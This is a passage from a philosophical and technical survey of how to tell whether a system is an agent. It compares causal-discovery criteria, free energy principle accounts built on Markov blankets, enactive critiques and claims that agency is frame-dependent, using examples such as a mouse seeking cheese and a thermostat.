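In the last two rows, the model is information that somebody could extract from the agent's choices. The theorems do not show that the agent consults a separate component or imagines the future before acting. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous, and that one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing a world model. But the extracted information is about the real environment, and an observer can check it. This makes it stronger evidence of knowledge than a consistent interpretation of the system, which can be about a world that does not exist.

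The result depends on a premise that few of the standard test cases meet. A thermostat and AlphaGo's policy network each pursue only one outcome, so neither is a general agent in the required sense. Animals don't observe the full state of their surroundings, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to agents that observe only part of it.

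The theorems also show only that sufficiently capable agents contain models, not that everything containing a model is an agent. A weather forecasting program may have an excellent model of the atmosphere without trying to influence the weather.

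## Which systems the free energy accounts call agents

Most researchers who work with the free energy principle do not think a Markov blanket is enough for agency, though their wording can suggest otherwise. Kirchhoff and colleagues write in their introduction that we can think of anything with a blanket as at least a rudimentary "agent", but a few pages later they warn against inferring from a blanket that a system is autonomous. They and others have since proposed several further conditions for agency in a stricter sense.

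### Mere and adaptive active inference

Kirchhoff and colleagues base their warning on the two pendulums that hang from a shared beam. They treat the beam as the blanket between the pendulums, because the pendulums stop affecting each other when it is clamped. Over whole histories, however, the beam fails as a blanket, because both pendulums push it. Once the pendulums swing in step, each one's motion carries a lot of information about the other's. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore describe each pendulum as a model of the other, and both as engaged in "mere" active inference.

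The pendulums cannot change their situation. Kirchhoff and colleagues hold that autonomy requires adaptive active inference, in which a system compares possible actions by the surprise it can expect from each and takes the one with the least. To do this, the system needs a model with temporal depth, meaning a model of future states and how they depend on its actions. If pendulums had such a model and could jump, they would look for beams whose tiny movements revealed other pendulums.

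A more realistic example is an animal near a river that can't swim. It can't learn by trial and error that it would drown, so it needs expectations about an action it has never taken. Kirchhoff and colleagues suggest that natural selection supplies these expectations. Curious animals fall in and die, and later generations behave as if they expected never to be in water.

This example doesn't show that the animal needs temporal depth. An inherited reflex to turn back at the sight of water would keep it out of the river just as well as imagining drowning would, and the reflex depends only on the present. To tell the two apart, we would have to change what happens to animals that step onto the river, for instance by letting it freeze, and see whether the animal starts to cross. Kenton and colleagues propose this kind of experiment.

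Kirchhoff and colleagues also accept an odd consequence of their view. If planning is a way to reduce surprise, the ideal is a world so predictable that nobody needs to plan, and a perfectly successful agent would end up like a pendulum. Their example is the sea squirt, which digests its brain once it has attached to a suitable spot.

### Kinds of particle

Friston and colleagues define the relevant differences by couplings and noise. They sort particles into three contrasting pairs:

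| Kind of particle | Definition |
|---|---|
| Inert | It has no active states. |
| Active | It has active states. |
| Dissipative | Random fluctuations disturb its states. |
| Conservative | It is active, and fluctuations affect it so little that it always follows its most likely path. |
| Ordinary | Its active states act directly on its internal states. |
| Strange | It is conservative, its active states affect its internal states only by way of its sensory states, and its internal states encode beliefs about its own actions as well as the outside. |

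The internal states of an inert particle have no effect on anything outside them, so no observer could find out whether they infer anything. Friston and colleagues give the interior of a black hole as an example. They argue that this limits the theory to active particles and so excludes panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. But the limit is loose, since a particle can be active merely because some part of it pushes on its surroundings.

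They also suggest that one could regard all large objects as conservative, because random fluctuations average out in them. A conservative particle's sensations completely determine its actions. It behaves like a thermostat, in that it seems to act to bring its sensations back to what its internal states predict.

### Expected free energy

Friston and colleagues argue that conservative particles also look as if they have purposes, because we can describe their actions as minimising expected free energy. For a possible course of action, this is

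expected free energy = expected cost − expected information gain

The cost of a sensation is its surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability that a particle of this kind has that sensation. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs about the outside after and before the sensation. Both are averaged over the sensations the action might lead to.

*Carving teleology at its joints* (Beni and Friston, 2024) gives the example of someone who could take a gentle sip of tea to test its temperature. Suppose the tea is equally likely to be drinkable or too hot. A gentle sip leads to pleasant warmth or a slight sting, a gulp to pleasant warmth or a scald, and waiting to no sensation. Suppose also that the person typically feels pleasant warmth 50% of the time, nothing 30%, a sting 15% and a scald 5%.

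| Action | Expected cost | Expected information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Sip gently | 1.30 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Gulp | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.15 |

Waiting has the lowest expected loss, but she learns nothing about the tea by waiting. The gentle sip has the lowest expected free energy because it is informative and at worst it stings.

Without preferences, an agent acts only out of curiosity. Friston and colleagues describe a simulated agent that looks at a picture of a face through a small moving window, with three hypotheses about what the picture might show. It moves its gaze each time to where it expects to learn most, and it does not go straight back to a place it has just looked at, because little is left to learn there.

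Expected free energy gives definite instructions for designing such agents, but it adds much less as a description of a physical particle. Friston and colleagues prove that for a conservative particle, the expected free energy of a course of action equals its surprisal. The course of action with the lowest expected free energy is therefore just the one the particle is most likely to take.

### Why only strange particles infer their own actions

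An ordinary particle's belief about the outside is conditional on the whole blanket, including the active states. Its own action is therefore part of the evidence and does not have to be inferred. In a strange particle, the internal states receive input only from the sensory states, so the particle's action is one of the hidden causes of what it senses.

Suppose an animal moves whenever it pushes or a current carries it, and each happens half the time, independently of the other. If the push is part of the animal's evidence, as in an ordinary particle, then movement without a push must be due to the current, while after a push the probability of a current is still 1/2. If the animal feels only the movement, as in a strange particle, it has to infer both causes, and each has a probability of 2/3.

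The animal in the example is uncertain because it has only one sensation at one moment. But strange particles must also be conservative, and a conservative particle's complete sensory path determines its active path. The exact belief about past actions would therefore give a probability of 1 to whatever the particle did. The particle can be uncertain about its actions only if its beliefs are approximate or the actions are in the future, for which the sensations have not yet arrived.

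Friston and colleagues illustrate strange particles with a simulated arm that produces something like handwriting. Its internal states encode the belief that several points in space take turns attracting the finger. They predict the bodily and visual sensations that should result, and the active states apply forces to the joints until the actual sensations match. The model contains no belief that anyone is writing. Friston and colleagues suggest that a fish that seems to us to hunt for food may similarly believe that the water carries it to its meals.

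### A sense of agency

*Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, 2024) counts the fish as an agent in a minimal sense, because its active states depend on its internal states. This condition is very weak, and even the pendulums arguably meet it. But the fish lacks a sense of agency. It has beliefs about its actions and the water, but none about its own internal states, so it can't represent those states as the source of its actions.

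Sandved-Smith and Da Costa build up to a sense of agency in steps:

1. A particle is anything with a Markov blanket over some period. Unlike Friston and colleagues, they do not require it to have beliefs.
2. A cognitive particle has internal states that encode beliefs about the outside.
3. A metacognitive particle also has higher-level internal states that encode beliefs about the lower-level ones, and so about its own beliefs.
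4. An active metacognitive particle has a second blanket inside it, through which the higher level can act on the lower level. They call this mental action, and shifting one's attention is an example.

If such a particle is also strange, its higher level can form a joint belief Q(m, a) about its lower-level internal states m and its actions a. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa identify this belief with the sense of agency, and they measure its strength by

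D( Q(m, a), Q(m) Q(a) )

which is the amount of information that m and a carry about each other, according to the particle. Suppose the higher level gives even odds that the lower level expects to push or expects to keep still. If the lower level expects to push, it gives pushing a probability of 0.9, and otherwise 0.1. The strength is then 0.37 nats. It is zero if the particle believes its internal states and its actions are unrelated.

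If the higher level becomes certain that the lower level expects to push, m no longer varies and the strength drops to zero. By this measure, a system with no doubt about its own intentions would have no sense of agency. The measure also doesn't account for causal direction, so it can't distinguish the belief that my intentions cause my movements from the belief that something else causes both. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa predict that the measure will track people's behaviour in an experiment where they have to work out which of several squares they control. They leave the exact conditions for the existence of metacognitive particles to future work.

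### Grading goals by temporal depth

Beni and Friston use the same theory to grade goal-directedness. They adopt the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between organisms that act purposefully and historical processes, such as evolution, that lead to an outcome without purpose. We can describe both as minimising free energy, so they propose to separate the two by the temporal depth of each system's model.

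Beni and Friston attribute genuine agency only to systems that plan by comparing the consequences of possible actions. Someone who adds cold milk to her tea, for example, does so because of what she expects the milk to do. The tea itself lacks this temporal depth, since its rate of cooling depends only on the present difference between its temperature and the room's. We gain nothing by crediting it with expectations, even though we can describe it as heading for room temperature. In their view, evolution has no temporal depth either, because selection works on the organisms that exist now and does not compare possible futures.

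They offer this as an objective measure but give no procedure for calculating it. They often describe the tea and evolution as Markovian, meaning that the future depends only on the present state, and the planner as non-Markovian. As a claim about physical behaviour, this doesn't distinguish the planner from the other two. Her memories and plans are part of the present state of her brain, so a full description of her could be just as Markovian as one of the tea. The difference has to lie in what her internal states represent, and outside observers can often explain the same behaviour with several models.

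The criterion is unsettled, and these accounts treat single cells differently. Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that every biological system must have a model with temporal depth. Beni and Friston list a single cell among the systems that may lack advanced agency. Friston and colleagues describe cells' movement towards or away from chemicals as largely reflexive, and say they deliberately left the relevant timescale vague.

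### What is typical and what is good

In all these accounts, a system's goals are defined by its usual behaviour. Friston and colleagues interpret a system's most likely paths as its "preferred trajectories". Beni and Friston similarly quantify a system's apparent purpose by its characteristic states. This approach does not distinguish what is good for a system from what is typical of it.

Suppose the tea drinker is careless, and her typical sensations are a scald 50% of the time, pleasant warmth 30%, nothing 15% and a sting 5%. Gulping then has an expected free energy of 0.26, compared with 1.41 for a gentle sip and 1.90 for waiting. Under the theory, she therefore prefers to gulp and seeks out scalds, although the obvious description is that she keeps making the same mistake.

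One possible reply is that the theory describes what a system must be like given that it exists, so a state that destroys the system can't count as one of its goals. This rules out death as a goal, but not scalds, chronic illness or constant hunger, which an animal can survive for years.

Another reply uses the riverbank example. The relevant expectations might come from natural selection and belong to the species rather than to one individual's record. This gives a plausible standard by which the careless drinker goes wrong. But the standard now depends on a history of selection, which is not part of the free energy principle, and an affliction that is common in a species is still typical of it.

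The problem doesn't arise in simulations, because the modeller writes the preferences into the model. A simulated tea drinker can expect pleasant warmth no matter how often she scalds herself. But then the goal comes from the modeller, and the physics of the system does not explain it.

### The enactive objections

Enactive researchers, who see mind as continuous with life, trace the problem to the idea that an organism is basically something that persists. *Laying down a forking path* (Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, 2022) compares organisms with a crystal that forms in a saturated solution. The crystal organises itself, holds together and lasts, but once formed it just stays there, whereas a cell has to keep regenerating the network of processes that produces it. A system can be in a steady state and have a Markov blanket without producing itself in this way.

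They also reject the claim by Kirchhoff and colleagues that a blanket captures operational closure. A network is operationally closed if every process in it depends on some other process in the network and helps to sustain at least one. This definition allows direct contact between inside and outside. Ionising radiation and gravity act directly on the inside of a cell, and viruses get in, yet the network can survive. Some of the processes that keep a bacterium distinct from its surroundings, such as its immune defences against viruses, are not at its boundary.

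Di Paolo and colleagues object mainly to how these accounts treat history. In a steady state, the probability of each state never changes. But when an infant progresses from crawling to walking, the set of things it can do changes, and so do the variables needed to describe it. They doubt that temporal depth helps, because a model of the sequences of muscle movements in crawling does not by itself generate the new sequences needed for walking.

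Friston and colleagues' version for whole paths no longer assumes a steady state, so this objection, as stated, doesn't apply to it. But they still assume that the variables and the laws governing them stay the same over the period described. They can describe the infant when it crawls and when it walks, but they still can't describe the transition between the two. Di Paolo and colleagues say that they have not proved such a theory impossible.

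Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, reply that it is too early to call the two approaches incompatible. They propose that each process in an organism has its own blanket. One process enables another if its active states help to maintain the sensory states that the other needs to continue. If these relations run in a circle, the processes together keep the organism going. This comes much closer to operational closure than a single blanket around the whole organism does. But the account now relies on what each process needs, which a blanket doesn't specify. Kiverstein and his co-authors accept that the free energy principle needs enactive ideas to explain why anything matters to an organism.

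The philosopher Kathryn Nave makes this point in *A Drive to Survive* (2025). According to *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026), she argues that an organism produces and repairs its own boundary, whereas a Markov blanket is a statistical structure that exists relative to a model. Explaining autonomy by the blanket therefore assumes the organisation that needs explaining. Nave finds a similar circularity in accounts of learning that start with a model and only adjust its parameters.

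### Measuring what information is worth to a system

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics*, define a standard that doesn't depend on what is typical. They ask how much a system's information about its environment contributes to its survival, and they answer by destroying that information:

1. Choose a system, an environment and a period of time.
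2. Calculate the system's viability at the end of the period. They define viability as negative entropy, so it is high when the system remains within a small range of states.
3. Scramble the starting conditions by replacing p(system, environment) with p(system) p(environment). Each side keeps its own probabilities, but neither now carries any information about the other.
4. Let everything run as before and calculate the viability again. The loss is the value of the information.

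They also scramble only some of the information, to find the smallest amount that must be left intact to keep viability at its original level. This amount is the system's semantic information, and they connect agency with having a lot of it.

Suppose an animal remembers which of four places has food (2 bits) and which of two colours the nearest flower is (1 bit). If it finds the food, it will be in one of 2¹⁰ equally likely states, an entropy of 10 bits. If it doesn't, it will die and decay into one of 2²⁰ equally likely states, or 20 bits. It always finds the food with its memory intact, but only a quarter of the time with its memory scrambled. Scrambling therefore raises the entropy of its final state from 10 bits to 18.3: an average of 17.5 bits, plus 0.8 bits for the uncertainty about whether it finds the food. The information thus adds 8.3 bits of viability. Scrambling only the colour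 makes no difference, so only the 2 bits about the food are semantic.

A rock would last just as long if its information were scrambled, so that information has no value for the rock. By the same standard, a habit isn't good for an animal merely because it is common. But low entropy is only a rough stand-in for being alive. Information that led an animal to freeze solid in a glacier could count as valuable, because a frozen body stays within a small range of states. The method also leaves out every goal except the system's own persistence. For example, a salmon that swims upstream to spawn and then dies uses a great deal of information for something other than prolonging its life.

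### Organisation first, blankets afterwards

López-Díaz and Gershenson agree with the enactive critics that self-production has to come first, but they keep the statistical tools. They begin with a diagram of which processes in an organism make or maintain which others. They then give each process its own timescale, because enzymes, membranes and other parts wear out and need replacing at different rates. This turns the diagram into a network of probabilistic dependencies over time, and they use Pearl's rule to find Markov blankets in that network. A blanket found this way describes an organism that they have already identified on other grounds, so it can't explain why the organism exists. Active inference can't explain this either, and they treat it as one useful way to describe how some organisms cope with uncertainty. They also think their approach answers Nave's worry about circularity,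 because the organism's own processes produce the model.

They separate four conditions that other accounts often run together:

| Condition | What the system does | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It makes and maintains the structures that its own processes depend on. | Order that lasts without maintaining itself |
| Goal-directedness | It tends towards states and processes that keep it viable. | A goal that somebody else sets, or a drift into equilibrium |
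| Agency | It adjusts its dealings with its environment in anticipation, by means of structures it maintains itself. | Fixed feedback on variables chosen from outside |
| Open-endedness | It changes which variables, senses and actions matter to its future. | Adjusting parameters within a fixed set of possibilities |

The proposed test for anticipation has two parts. Investigators first check whether some of the system's internal variables improve predictions of its future viability over those made from its present surroundings and reactions alone. They then disrupt those variables and check whether this impairs the actions that keep the system viable more than equal but unspecific damage does in a control. The system has to pass both parts, because internal variables might predict the future without affecting behaviour, or affect behaviour only as ordinary feedback does.

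This test would help in the riverbank case, where avoiding the water was not enough to show that the animal looks ahead. It also brings the free energy tradition closer to the causal one, since both now rely on interventions. But investigators must first specify which variables count as viability, so they can't use the test to discover what is good for a system that nobody understands yet.

So far, López-Díaz and Gershenson have only predicted how various systems would score. They expect artificial vesicles that grow and reproduce to show little anticipation, and they suggest looking for it in the slime mould *Physarum*, a single cell that coordinates its behaviour without a nervous system. López-Díaz and Gershenson would conclude that their measures are too permissive if the vesicles scored as strong agents.

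## How far the verdict depends on the observer's choices

Anyone who applies these criteria must first make some choices. López-Díaz and Gershenson require an investigator to specify which variables count as viability. Maximum entropy goal-directedness requires a choice of target variables, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this kind of freedom that goal-directedness is not objective. For both families of criteria, it is unclear whether classifying something as an agent reflects a fact about the system or about the model that somebody chose to build of it.

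### Blankets in the model and blankets in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues raise this doubt about the free energy family. They argue that a Pearl blanket is a feature of the model, which statisticians use to save work and never take for a physical boundary, while a Friston blanket is meant to be a feature of the system being modelled. They find that researchers switch between the two, sometimes from one page to the next, and treat the same blanket as a statistical boundary, a spatial boundary and the limit of what an organism can know.

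Their main example is a simulation from Friston's *Life as we know it*. Particles, in the ordinary sense, move through a fluid under short-range forces and gather into a blob. Friston recorded which particles affected which electrochemically, took the eight most densely connected ones as the internal states, and used Pearl's rule to find their blanket. The blanket surrounds the internal particles much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

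This apparent discovery rests on several choices. Friston picked the number eight. The particles also exert Newtonian forces on one another, which he left out of the graph without giving a reason. And when forces are short-range and particles are crowded, the neighbours of a tight cluster are almost certain to surround it.

More generally, a blanket can't tell us what the inside is, because we have to choose an inside before we can look for its blanket. Bruineberg and his co-authors illustrate the problem with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each make neurons in the spinal cord fire, and the neurons make the leg kick:

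doctor's intention → hammer → spinal neurons ← brain's command ← patient's intention

spinal neurons → kick ← someone else moving the leg

If we choose the brain's command as the inside, its Pearl blanket consists of the patient's intention, the spinal neurons and the hammer. The hammer is included because it and the command both act on the spinal neurons. This blanket also obeys Friston's rules about what can act on what, with the hammer as a sensory state. But the hammer is in the doctor's hand, so the blanket is not the boundary of the patient. If we choose the spinal neurons as the inside instead, the blanket still isn't the patient's boundary, because it contains both the hammer and the other person who moves the leg.

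One could object that the graph is too crude, since the hammer affects the neurons only by stretching a tendon. If we add the tendon, it replaces the hammer in the blanket of the brain's command. This moves the boundary from the doctor's hand to the patient's knee, although nothing about the patient has changed. Bruineberg and colleagues doubt that such refinements have a natural end, because one can always look for a cause closer to the neurons.

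They conclude that supporters of the free energy principle face a dilemma. If a blanket is a feature of a useful model, it is uncontroversial but can't settle where an organism ends. If it is a real boundary, that has to follow from a further premise about how the model relates to the world, such as that the world itself consists of the model's mathematical structure. Somebody may want to defend such a premise, but the conclusion about boundaries would then depend on it and not on the mathematics alone. They find both views of blankets in a single 2019 paper, in which Ramstead, Friston and others write of "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries" and later of "placing our Markov blanket around Homo sapiens".

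### The "Markov blanket trick"

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Markov Blanket Trick* that the free energy principle is only a way of extending Bayesian inference to every domain by means of Markov blankets. In their view, one can take some dynamics, afterwards divide the variables into an inside, an outside and a boundary between them, and then describe the inside as inferring the outside. They also argue that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them.

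The charge is too strong as a claim about every possible system. The one-way chain of outdoors, wall and room has no blanket at a single moment, and relabelling its three temperatures will not give it one. But an observer who fails to find a blanket can condition on whole histories, divide the boundary into layers or make it thicker. With this much freedom, the observer will rarely fail to find one.

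*One person's modus ponens* (2022), a reply to Raja and his co-authors, accepts that their argument is valid but rejects the premise that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket. Beck and Ramstead's later simulation of a burning fuse supports this reply. But the more things have blankets, the less we learn about whether something is an agent by finding that it has one.

The verdict also depends on which variables the observer chooses. An animal moves, so no fixed region of space is its boundary. A contributor to the online discussion *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* suggests starting from a physical model and then defining suitable variables, such as the temperature of the animal's skin and the light that falls on it. These variables may well form a blanket that moves with the animal, but the observer must already know where its skin is to define them.

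*How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* argues that in biological agents the Markov property picks out neither a unique boundary nor one that stays fixed over time. It treats this as support for the view that minds can extend into bodies and surroundings, rather than as a defect.

### Three kinds of reply

The article on the two kinds of blanket drew 35 commentaries. *The Emperor Is Naked* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) organises its reply around three questions: whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what they commit us to believing about the world, and what they can explain.

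In *The empire strikes back*, Ramstead (2021) argues that Pearl blankets and Friston blankets are the same because both are Markov blankets, the first in static inference and the second in systems that change over time. He compares them to the numbers 1 and 2, which are the same numbers whether we treat them as natural numbers, with nothing between them, or as real numbers, with infinitely many numbers between them.

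Ramstead's comparison with numbers doesn't help him much. Bruineberg and colleagues worry that people take what holds for blankets in statistics to hold for blankets in nature, and the numbers are a case where something true in one setting is false in the other. Even if we agree that the two blankets are the same mathematical object, we still need a separate argument for each claim about organisms.

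Ramstead also defends an instrumentalist reading, on which scientific models are useful fictions that are literally false. On this reading, the free energy principle is physics, not metaphysics. A scientist models an organism as if it were modelling its world, and uses a Markov blanket to represent the organism's boundary. This accepts the modest side of the dilemma. Ramstead adds that scientists can compare rival models of a boundary by their Bayesian model evidence, which rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. This constrains the observer, but it only ranks models of the same data. As Bruineberg and colleagues point out, brain scans that measure whole regions of tissue can't support a model of single neurons, however good the method of comparison is.

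*Markov blankets as boundary conditions* (2022) offers a realist reply, arguing that blankets need not be mere tools. It holds that whether they are real depends on how physics distinguishes a system from its environment, which in turn requires a metaphysical foundation and a realist view of science. The paper thus grants that realism about blankets needs a further premise, and argues that we should accept it.

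Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, reject a strict choice between treating a blanket as a modelling tool and treating it as a real boundary. They argue that a modeller can start with the blanket as a tool and bring the model closer to describing a real boundary by gradually adding specific claims about mechanisms, such as how a cell produces its own boundary. They regard these additions as part of the explanation, whereas Bruineberg and his co-authors treat them as extra assumptions. Either way, evidence about self-production has to come from biology, not from the blanket.

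Seth and colleagues apply the same idea to the difference between being a model and having one. A Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed with spinning weights that control a valve. An outside observer can describe the governor as a model of its environment, but it does not have a model that it uses. Seth and colleagues think a brain that generates predictions of its sensory input does have one. They suggest testing the hypothesis that a system has a model by asking whether it leads to predictions that nobody would have made otherwise. This test is close to Dennett's reply about the lectern, and it means an observer can be wrong about whether a system has a model.

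*The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) takes a harsher view of what blankets can explain than the original article does. It argues that even if we accept Friston blankets as a theoretical concept, they do not explain what their supporters say they do.

### Leaving a variable out of a causal graph

The causal family's verdicts also depend on the modeller's choices, although an experimenter who intervenes by moving the cheese does learn something about the mouse. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a variable counts as a decision, a utility or a chance variable depends on which other variables the model includes. If the modeller leaves out a utility, the algorithms label its parents as utilities, and if the modeller leaves out a decision, the algorithms label its children as decisions.

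The mouse on the icy floor, which at first keeps its footing 75% of the time, shows how this happens.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Choice, position, cheese | choice | cheese |
| Choice, position | choice | position |
| Position, cheese | position | cheese |

In the second row, the modeller leaves out the variable for the cheese, which stays mostly on the right throughout. When the experimenter makes the floor so slippery that the mouse keeps its footing only a quarter of the time, the mouse switches from choosing right to choosing left. It ends up on the right 75% of the time both before and after the change. Position has no effects in this model, so the experimenter has no outgoing links to cut, and the arrow from the rule for position to the mouse's policy counts as terminal. The mouse therefore appears to value being on the right for its own sake.

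In the third row, the modeller has no variable for the mouse's choice. The mechanism variable for position now stands for how often the mouse ends up on each side. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left, the mouse goes from being on the right 75% of the time to the left 75% of the time. This response disappears if position makes no difference to getting cheese, so position becomes the decision.

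Kenton and colleagues use the example of a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines what kind of thermometer the factory makes, and the thermometer determines whether readings are correct. A modeller who includes all three variables finds that the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if they leave out correctness instead, it becomes the utility. Kenton and colleagues find each of these descriptions reasonable. They also argue that the models do not contradict each other, because the thermometer's mechanism variable differs between them. In the full model it is the way blueprints turn into thermometers, and in the model without a blueprint it is which thermometers get made.

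Their advice on choosing variables narrows the options somewhat. It should be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable, and its possible values should cover every case without overlapping. No value of one variable should rule out a value of another, so a modeller should not use separate variables for whether the mouse goes left and whether it goes right. They add that the level of detail may affect whether the algorithms find any agent.

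In the thermometer example, all three modellers find one agent with one goal and differ only in the labels they assign. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives a more worrying case, in which a modeller finds no agent because they draw the mechanisms as ordinary variables.

### The argument of *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*

Abel and colleagues generalise from such examples. They start from the account of agency by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, which they divide into four conditions: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt to reach it. To check these conditions, an observer has to make a set of choices, which they call a reference frame. They argue that each condition depends on an arbitrary choice, which would make any measurement of agency relative to a frame.

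The easiest case is the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which we can count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, if a program learns with a neural network, we can draw its boundary around the whole network or only around the last few layers. Where we draw the boundary can change which policy is optimal.

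Even a fixed boundary does not determine which side is the agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent is commonly defined as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history, and an environment as a rule that gives the probability of each observation. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that these definitions are symmetric. Swapping the sets of actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. So we could describe the maze as an agent that acts by placing cheese and observes where the mouse goes. Distinguishing the two requires a further test, such as whether the maze would place the cheese differently if the placement had different effects on the mouse.

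On the source of action, Abel and colleagues contrast a bird that flaps its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. They then rely on the admission by Kenton and colleagues to claim that, in some cases, one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another rules it out. The thermometer example does not support this claim, because every modeller finds an agent in it. The example with mechanisms drawn as ordinary variables does support it, if we regard both drawings as equally plausible.

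They argue that having a goal requires a frame, because we can describe anything with outputs as pursuing a goal. A rock might have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. They also cite a result about inferring rewards from behaviour: a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does, since every action is then optimal. An observer therefore needs an extra principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. But the possible principles needn't be equally good. A reward of zero is consistent with all behaviour because it predicts none, which is a good reason for the principle to favour almost any other hypothesis that fits.

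Their example for adaptation is a fixed policy that maps each observation to an action. We can call it adaptive because its output changes when its input changes, or non-adaptive because the mapping itself never changes. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the word "adaptive", since both statements about the policy are true and observers in either frame can accept them. Kenton and his co-authors avoid the ambiguity by counting only changes in the policy itself as adaptation.

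### From dependence to arbitrariness

The four claims do not by themselves imply that the verdict on agency changes from frame to frame. Once we have chosen a boundary, Abel and colleagues define an agent as a system that meets the other three conditions. Suppose a system has a goal but does not adapt in one frame, and adapts but has no goal in another. Whether it meets each of those two conditions depends on the frame, but it is not an agent in either frame. The verdict is sure to change only if observers may combine their choices freely, taking the goal from one frame and the kind of adaptation from another. With that much freedom, we could probably classify a rock as an agent, which is a reason to restrict the frames observers may use.

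In physics, too, measurements can depend on a reference frame without being arbitrary. A passenger sitting in a train has a speed of zero relative to the train and, say, 30 metres per second relative to the track. These figures don't conflict, because a rule converts one into the other. Observers on the train and beside the track also agree about some things, such as whether the passenger is moving relative to the driver. Frames for agency so far lack an equally general conversion rule and a list of what stays the same across frames.

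With causal graphs, one frame sometimes lets us derive the results of another but not the other way round, and this gives us a reason to prefer it that doesn't depend on anybody's purposes. Anyone who has the full model of the mouse can work out what the algorithms will find if we omit the cheese or the choice, as in the table. The model with only choice and position doesn't let us work out the full model's results, because a mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that simply likes the right-hand side behave identically as long as the cheese stays mostly on the right. The full model distinguishes them because only the first mouse changes its policy when the cheese moves.

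Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond treat level of detail similarly, since under their test for a valid abstraction an observer can be wrong about whether a group acts as one agent. Their definition of an agent also includes two of the observer's choices, the utility function and the standard of rationality. Abel and colleagues leave a general mathematical definition of frames and a proof of their main claim to future work. Following Dennett, they suggest that one could select frames by how well they predict or explain.

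Once an observer has fixed a frame, they often don't control the result. Observers don't choose whether the mouse's policy responds when the cheese moves, and Pearson didn't choose the result when chemical flux failed his test as the blanket of his self-replicating spots. Such results are informative only if the observer fixes the frame before seeing how the system behaves. The recipe that turns every deterministic machine into an agent copies the machine's behaviour into its supposed goal, so no behaviour could count against the claim that the machine is an agent. Likewise, no behaviour could count against a blanket that the observer widens until it fits.

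The verdict still depends on where the graph ends, and better experiments won't change that, because we can always add another variable after the last one. If the mouse wants cheese only because it is hungry, a model that includes hunger will label the cheese as a means, just as the full model labelled position. The algorithms can therefore show that the mouse pursues cheese and not the right-hand side, but they can never show that cheese is what it ultimately wants.

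## The same systems judged by each criterion

The thermostat is the easiest system to test fully, because we know how each part affects the next. Suppose the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room starts at the outdoor temperature. The thermostat turns the heater on if the sensor reads below 20, and the heater adds 12 degrees.

### A heater that starts to cool

Kenton and colleagues suggest changing the heater so that it cools the room. If it lowers the temperature by 12 degrees, the best rule for reaching 20 degrees reverses.

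| Unit and outdoor temperature | Room if on | Room if off | Better choice | Thermostat's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater, 10° | 22° | 10° | on | on |
| Heater, 30° | 42° | 30° | off | off |
| Cooling unit, 10° | −2° | 10° | off | on |
| Cooling unit, 30° | 18° | 30° | on | off |

The thermostat sets the switch correctly on both days with the heater but incorrectly on both days with the cooling unit. Its rule stayed the same when the equipment changed, so there is no arrow from the mechanism for the room to the mechanism for the switch. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent.

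Kenton and colleagues add that designers who knew about the change would probably have built a different thermostat. If we count the designers as part of the system, the rule for the switch does respond to the change. It would stop responding if the switch had no effect on the room, because the designers would then have no reason to rewire it. In a model that ends with the room temperature, the switch is therefore a decision and the temperature a utility. Kenton and colleagues also accept that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent.

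Turning the dial to 18 also changes when the heater comes on, but this isn't adaptation in the required sense, because the dial sets the rule from outside and the effects of the switch haven't changed.

The first verdict concerns swapping the heater after it leaves the factory, and the second concerns swapping it before the designers began. If the designers are long dead, nothing we do to the heater today will change the rule, so the verdict on the larger system is a claim about what would have happened if the heater had been different when they started. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose interventions at several timescales, so we could ask whether a rule changes within the hour, in next year's model or never. They also call a fish more agentic than a thermostat, which ranks the thermostat low on the scale instead of excluding it. Three of the paper's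 five authors also worked on *Discovering Agents*.

The thermostat does much better on the score from *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. With a normal heater, it always makes the better of two choices, so it gets the maximum score of 0.69 nats per decision for keeping the room near 20 degrees. With the cooling unit, it always makes the worse choice, but the unsigned score is still 0.69. Only the signed version would distinguish the two cases.

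### The thermostat as a particle

To apply the free energy account, we have to sort the thermostat and the room into the four kinds of state.

| Kind of state | Part | What acts on it directly |
|---|---|---|
| External | room temperature | heater, weather |
| Sensory | sensor reading | room temperature |
| Internal | state of the controller | sensor reading |
| Active | heater power | controller |

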